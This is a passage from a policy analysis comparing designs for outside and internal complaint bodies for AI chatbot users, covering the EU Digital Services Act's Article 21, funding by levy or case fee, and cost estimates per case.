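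A developer could also set up an internal court, a panel of its own staff that hears users' appeals and that managers can't overrule. Ogunleye's internal ombudsman is a milder version. Such a panel would have the conversation logs from the first day, which no outside body is guaranteed. It could settle the clear cases quickly, as the Canadian banks' own ombudsmen seem to have done in 2001. But the developer would appoint and pay the panel and write its rules.

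Companies' first reactions to complaints are another reason to doubt internal courts. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, a vice-president there accused the user of lying, then retracted the accusation after other users objected, according to Pi and Proctor. An internal court would work best as a first stage with a deadline, after which the user could go to an outside body. Australia's duty of care includes only the internal stage. Online services will need an internal dispute process, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*.

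### Does Article 21 cover chatbots?

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with online platforms to a certified body, and the European Union could extend it to chatbots. Most chatbot conversations fall outside it now because the Act defines online platforms as services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public, and a private answer goes to only one user. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine under the Act, but Article 21 doesn't apply to search engines.

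Some AI products probably fall under the article already. If a user publishes a chatbot character for strangers to talk to, or posts an AI-generated video to an app's public feed, the company is distributing that user's material. A user whose character the company removes should be able to go to a certified body. Someone who reports an answer Grok posted publicly on X probably can too, if X leaves it up. Companies may well dispute which products the article covers.

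Extending Article 21 to all AI services would help the translator whose account the company closed, because the article already covers suspensions. It would do much less for the woman who got the wrong tax deadline, because the certified bodies judge how a platform applied the law or its own terms to what users post. A wrong answer isn't a decision about a user's post, so legislators would need to write a new standard for it. They would also need to fix the article's existing weaknesses. Otherwise, AI companies could ignore requests for logs and the resulting decisions, as some platforms do now.

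### The six-point comparison

Six features of redress bodies have mattered most in the evidence from finance, cars and online platforms. Firms favour bodies they can choose or leave, and they gain when they can influence who decides cases. Case fees encourage firms to pay complainants to drop their cases. A body that can't get a company's records issues default decisions, and one that can't bind the company lets it settle for low amounts. If the body doesn't report to a regulator, a refund to one customer doesn't help the others.

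The table compares each design against these points. Ogunleye's row is based on her 2023 summary, and the last row assumes that the EU applies Article 21 unchanged to AI services.

| Design | Must companies join? | Who picks the decision-maker? | How is payment set? | Can it get records? | Do decisions bind the company? | Does it report to a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogunleye's AI ombudsman | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Keeps a public record of incidents |
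| Ada Lovelace Institute's pilot | Not stated | Not stated | Government pays for the pilot | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Pi and Proctor's AI ombudsman | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| The ACCC's digital ombudsman | Yes, with penalties | Not settled | Not settled | Yes | Yes | Refers systemic issues |
| Yoshino and Lemos's outside board | No | The board | Irrevocable funding, amount not stated | Not stated | Some do | Publishes its decisions |
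| Internal court | No | The company | By the company | Yes | If the company's rules say so | No |
| Article 21, extended to AI | Yes, above a size threshold | The user picks the body, which picks the reviewer | Fee per case, no more than the cost | No | No | Annual report |

The first three proposals answer almost none of these questions, partly because they were written to persuade governments that a gap existed, which doesn't require details such as a fee schedule. But a government could adopt any of them and end up with either a strong, independent ombudsman or something like the Californian car forums.

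The ACCC's version has the strongest powers, but nobody has settled who would fund it or appoint its decision-makers. Yoshino and Lemos thought carefully about protecting the outside board's members, but no company would have to create or join such a board.

A government could combine the ACCC's powers with British rules on funding and appointments. Companies would have to join, a public authority would appoint the board and approve the budget, and the ombudsman's own staff would assign cases. This design would address all six points using measures that already exist.

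### What 10,000 cases would cost

If an AI service had a billion users and one in every 100,000 took a complaint to an outside body each year, there would be 10,000 cases a year. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charges a fee of £680 per case. At that rate, the complaints would cost the company £6.8 million a year, or about two-thirds of a penny per user.

The actual cost is probably higher, because the British service also charges a levy. Its levy and case fees together come to about £1,000 for each case it plans to resolve, so 10,000 cases would cost about £10 million. That is still less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta promised its Oversight Board, which decides a few dozen cases a year.

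The complaint rate is the least certain assumption. The table combines the £680 fee with rates from two real schemes. The British service expects 266,500 cases this year, about one for every 200 adults. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 disputes in a year, roughly one for every 19,000 people in the EU.

| Complaints a year | Cases per billion users | Cost in fees |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 users | 10,000 | £6.8 million |
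| One per 19,000 (Appeals Centre Europe) | about 53,000 | £36 million |
| One per 1,000 | 1 million | £680 million |
| One per 200 (British financial complaints) | 5 million | £3.4 billion |

The figure in the last row is much too high for a chatbot today, because people have more money at stake with their banks than with a chatbot. It could become more realistic if AI agents start handling most people's shopping and bills.

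A national body, by contrast, could receive too few complaints to fund itself. If 30 million of the billion users live in Britain, a rate of one complaint per 100,000 users would produce 300 complaints and £204,000 in fees. That might pay for three or four people, which isn't enough to run an ombudsman. At low volumes it makes more sense to give AI complaints to an existing ombudsman, the first of Pi and Proctor's two options, or to have several countries share one.

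The choice between a levy and a case fee changes who pays. Suppose three companies together generate 11,010 cases, at a total cost of about £7.5 million. The levy below splits that total by number of users.

| Company | Users | Cases | Cost with case fees | Cost with a levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 10,000 | £6.8 million | £4.99 million |
| B | 500 million | 1,000 | £680,000 | £2.49 million |
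| C | 1 million | 10 | £6,800 | about £5,000 |

Company B has a fifth of Company A's complaint rate. It pays a tenth of what A pays under case fees and half under a levy. The levy is unfair to B if its low rate comes from good products and helpful support staff, but case fees reward B for hiding its complaints form if that is why the rate is low.

Case fees would also badly distort small claims. Suppose each of A's 10,000 complainants wants a refund of a £240 annual subscription. Refunding them all would cost £2.4 million, while contesting the complaints would cost £6.8 million in fees, so A would pay every complaint whether or not it had merit. Users might benefit for a year or two, but the body would never decide a case, and nobody would learn what A was doing wrong.

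A levy usually avoids this, because one more complaint hardly affects any single firm's bill, but it works less well when there are very few firms. A has two-thirds of the users, so if the levy rises with the caseload, each extra complaint about A adds about £450 to its bill. A public authority could weaken the link between complaints and the levy by fixing the levy for several years at a time. The body could also charge a small fee only for cases that go beyond the first stage, which would still give companies a reason to settle good complaints early.

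The body would also lose two-thirds of its income if A stopped paying the levy. A scheme for AI complaints would therefore need a legal power to collect the money, and probably a reserve as well. Banking ombudsmen face less of this risk because they have many more members, although a few large banks still account for most of their cases.

### Objections and replies

Critics can argue that an industry body would help companies avoid stronger laws. American carmakers did something like this when they persuaded legislators to recognise their complaint forums. In Canada, reviewers recommended binding powers for the banking ombudsman in 2011, but it still doesn't have them. Having an ombudsman probably made the problem seem less urgent, though we can't know whether Canada would have acted sooner without one.

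An AI company could make the same use of a voluntary board. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argue against a private right to sue on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, because they say it leads to frivolous lawsuits. People who believe that may support an ombudsman that explicitly replaces the right to sue.

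Legislators can set up a redress body without limiting people's right to sue. A British bank customer can use the ombudsman, reject the decision and still sue, and Australia's new law is meant to provide both a right to sue and outside dispute resolution. So this objection is strong against voluntary boards but much weaker against a statutory ombudsman that preserves people's legal rights.

Public bodies may instead be too slow and too poorly funded to keep up with AI companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a legal analysis, which found that Britain's data protection and equality regulators "do not have sufficient powers, resources, or sources of information." A government that underfunds its regulators is unlikely to fund an AI ombudsman generously for long, so a successful pilot would probably need another source of money.

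A compulsory levy on AI companies would help because the ombudsman's income wouldn't depend on each year's public budget, but it wouldn't guarantee fast service. Customers who complained to Canada's industry-funded ombudsman in 2025 waited up to eight weeks for an investigator. An AI company may replace a model or delete a conversation in less time than that, so an early order to preserve records would matter even more.

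A compulsory scheme may burden small developers. In *Digital Duty of Care*, a note on Australia's plans, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs doubts that even a new, low-risk service could meet the duty without measures such as an internal complaints process. Wells has since said that low-risk small businesses won't be covered, according to So.

The outside ombudsman's fees needn't be a large part of the burden. In the example above, C pays £6,800 for ten complaints, or £4,760 if the first three are free, as they are for British financial firms. Exempting every small company would be a mistake because a few engineers can run a companion chatbot that a million teenagers use. The number of users and the risk to them are better tests for exemption than the number of staff.

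Developers who publish open models need a separate rule. Charging a levy to someone who releases a model's weights but runs no service would make little sense, because they have no users to count and no income from the copies. A company that hosts the same model for the public should join the redress body like any other.

Finally, AI companies might leave a country that makes them join. Companies have sometimes withdrawn services in response to regulation. Meta stopped showing news in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy that spring after an order from the data protection authority, but made changes and restored access within about a month.

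A cost of two-thirds of a penny per user is unlikely to drive any company out of a large market. Awards would add little at this scale. If the ombudsman upheld 30% of the 10,000 complaints and awarded £360 each time, companies would owe another £1.1 million. A company might worry more about an order to change its model for everyone, or about handing over conversations that other users thought were private. A body that awards money, protects the records it receives and leaves changes that affect every user to a regulator would give companies less reason to withdraw.

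Small countries have less leverage. A company might decide that New Zealand isn't worth a separate complaints process, especially if the company has no office or assets there for a court to reach. New Zealand could join Australia's scheme instead, so a company would have to leave both markets to avoid it.
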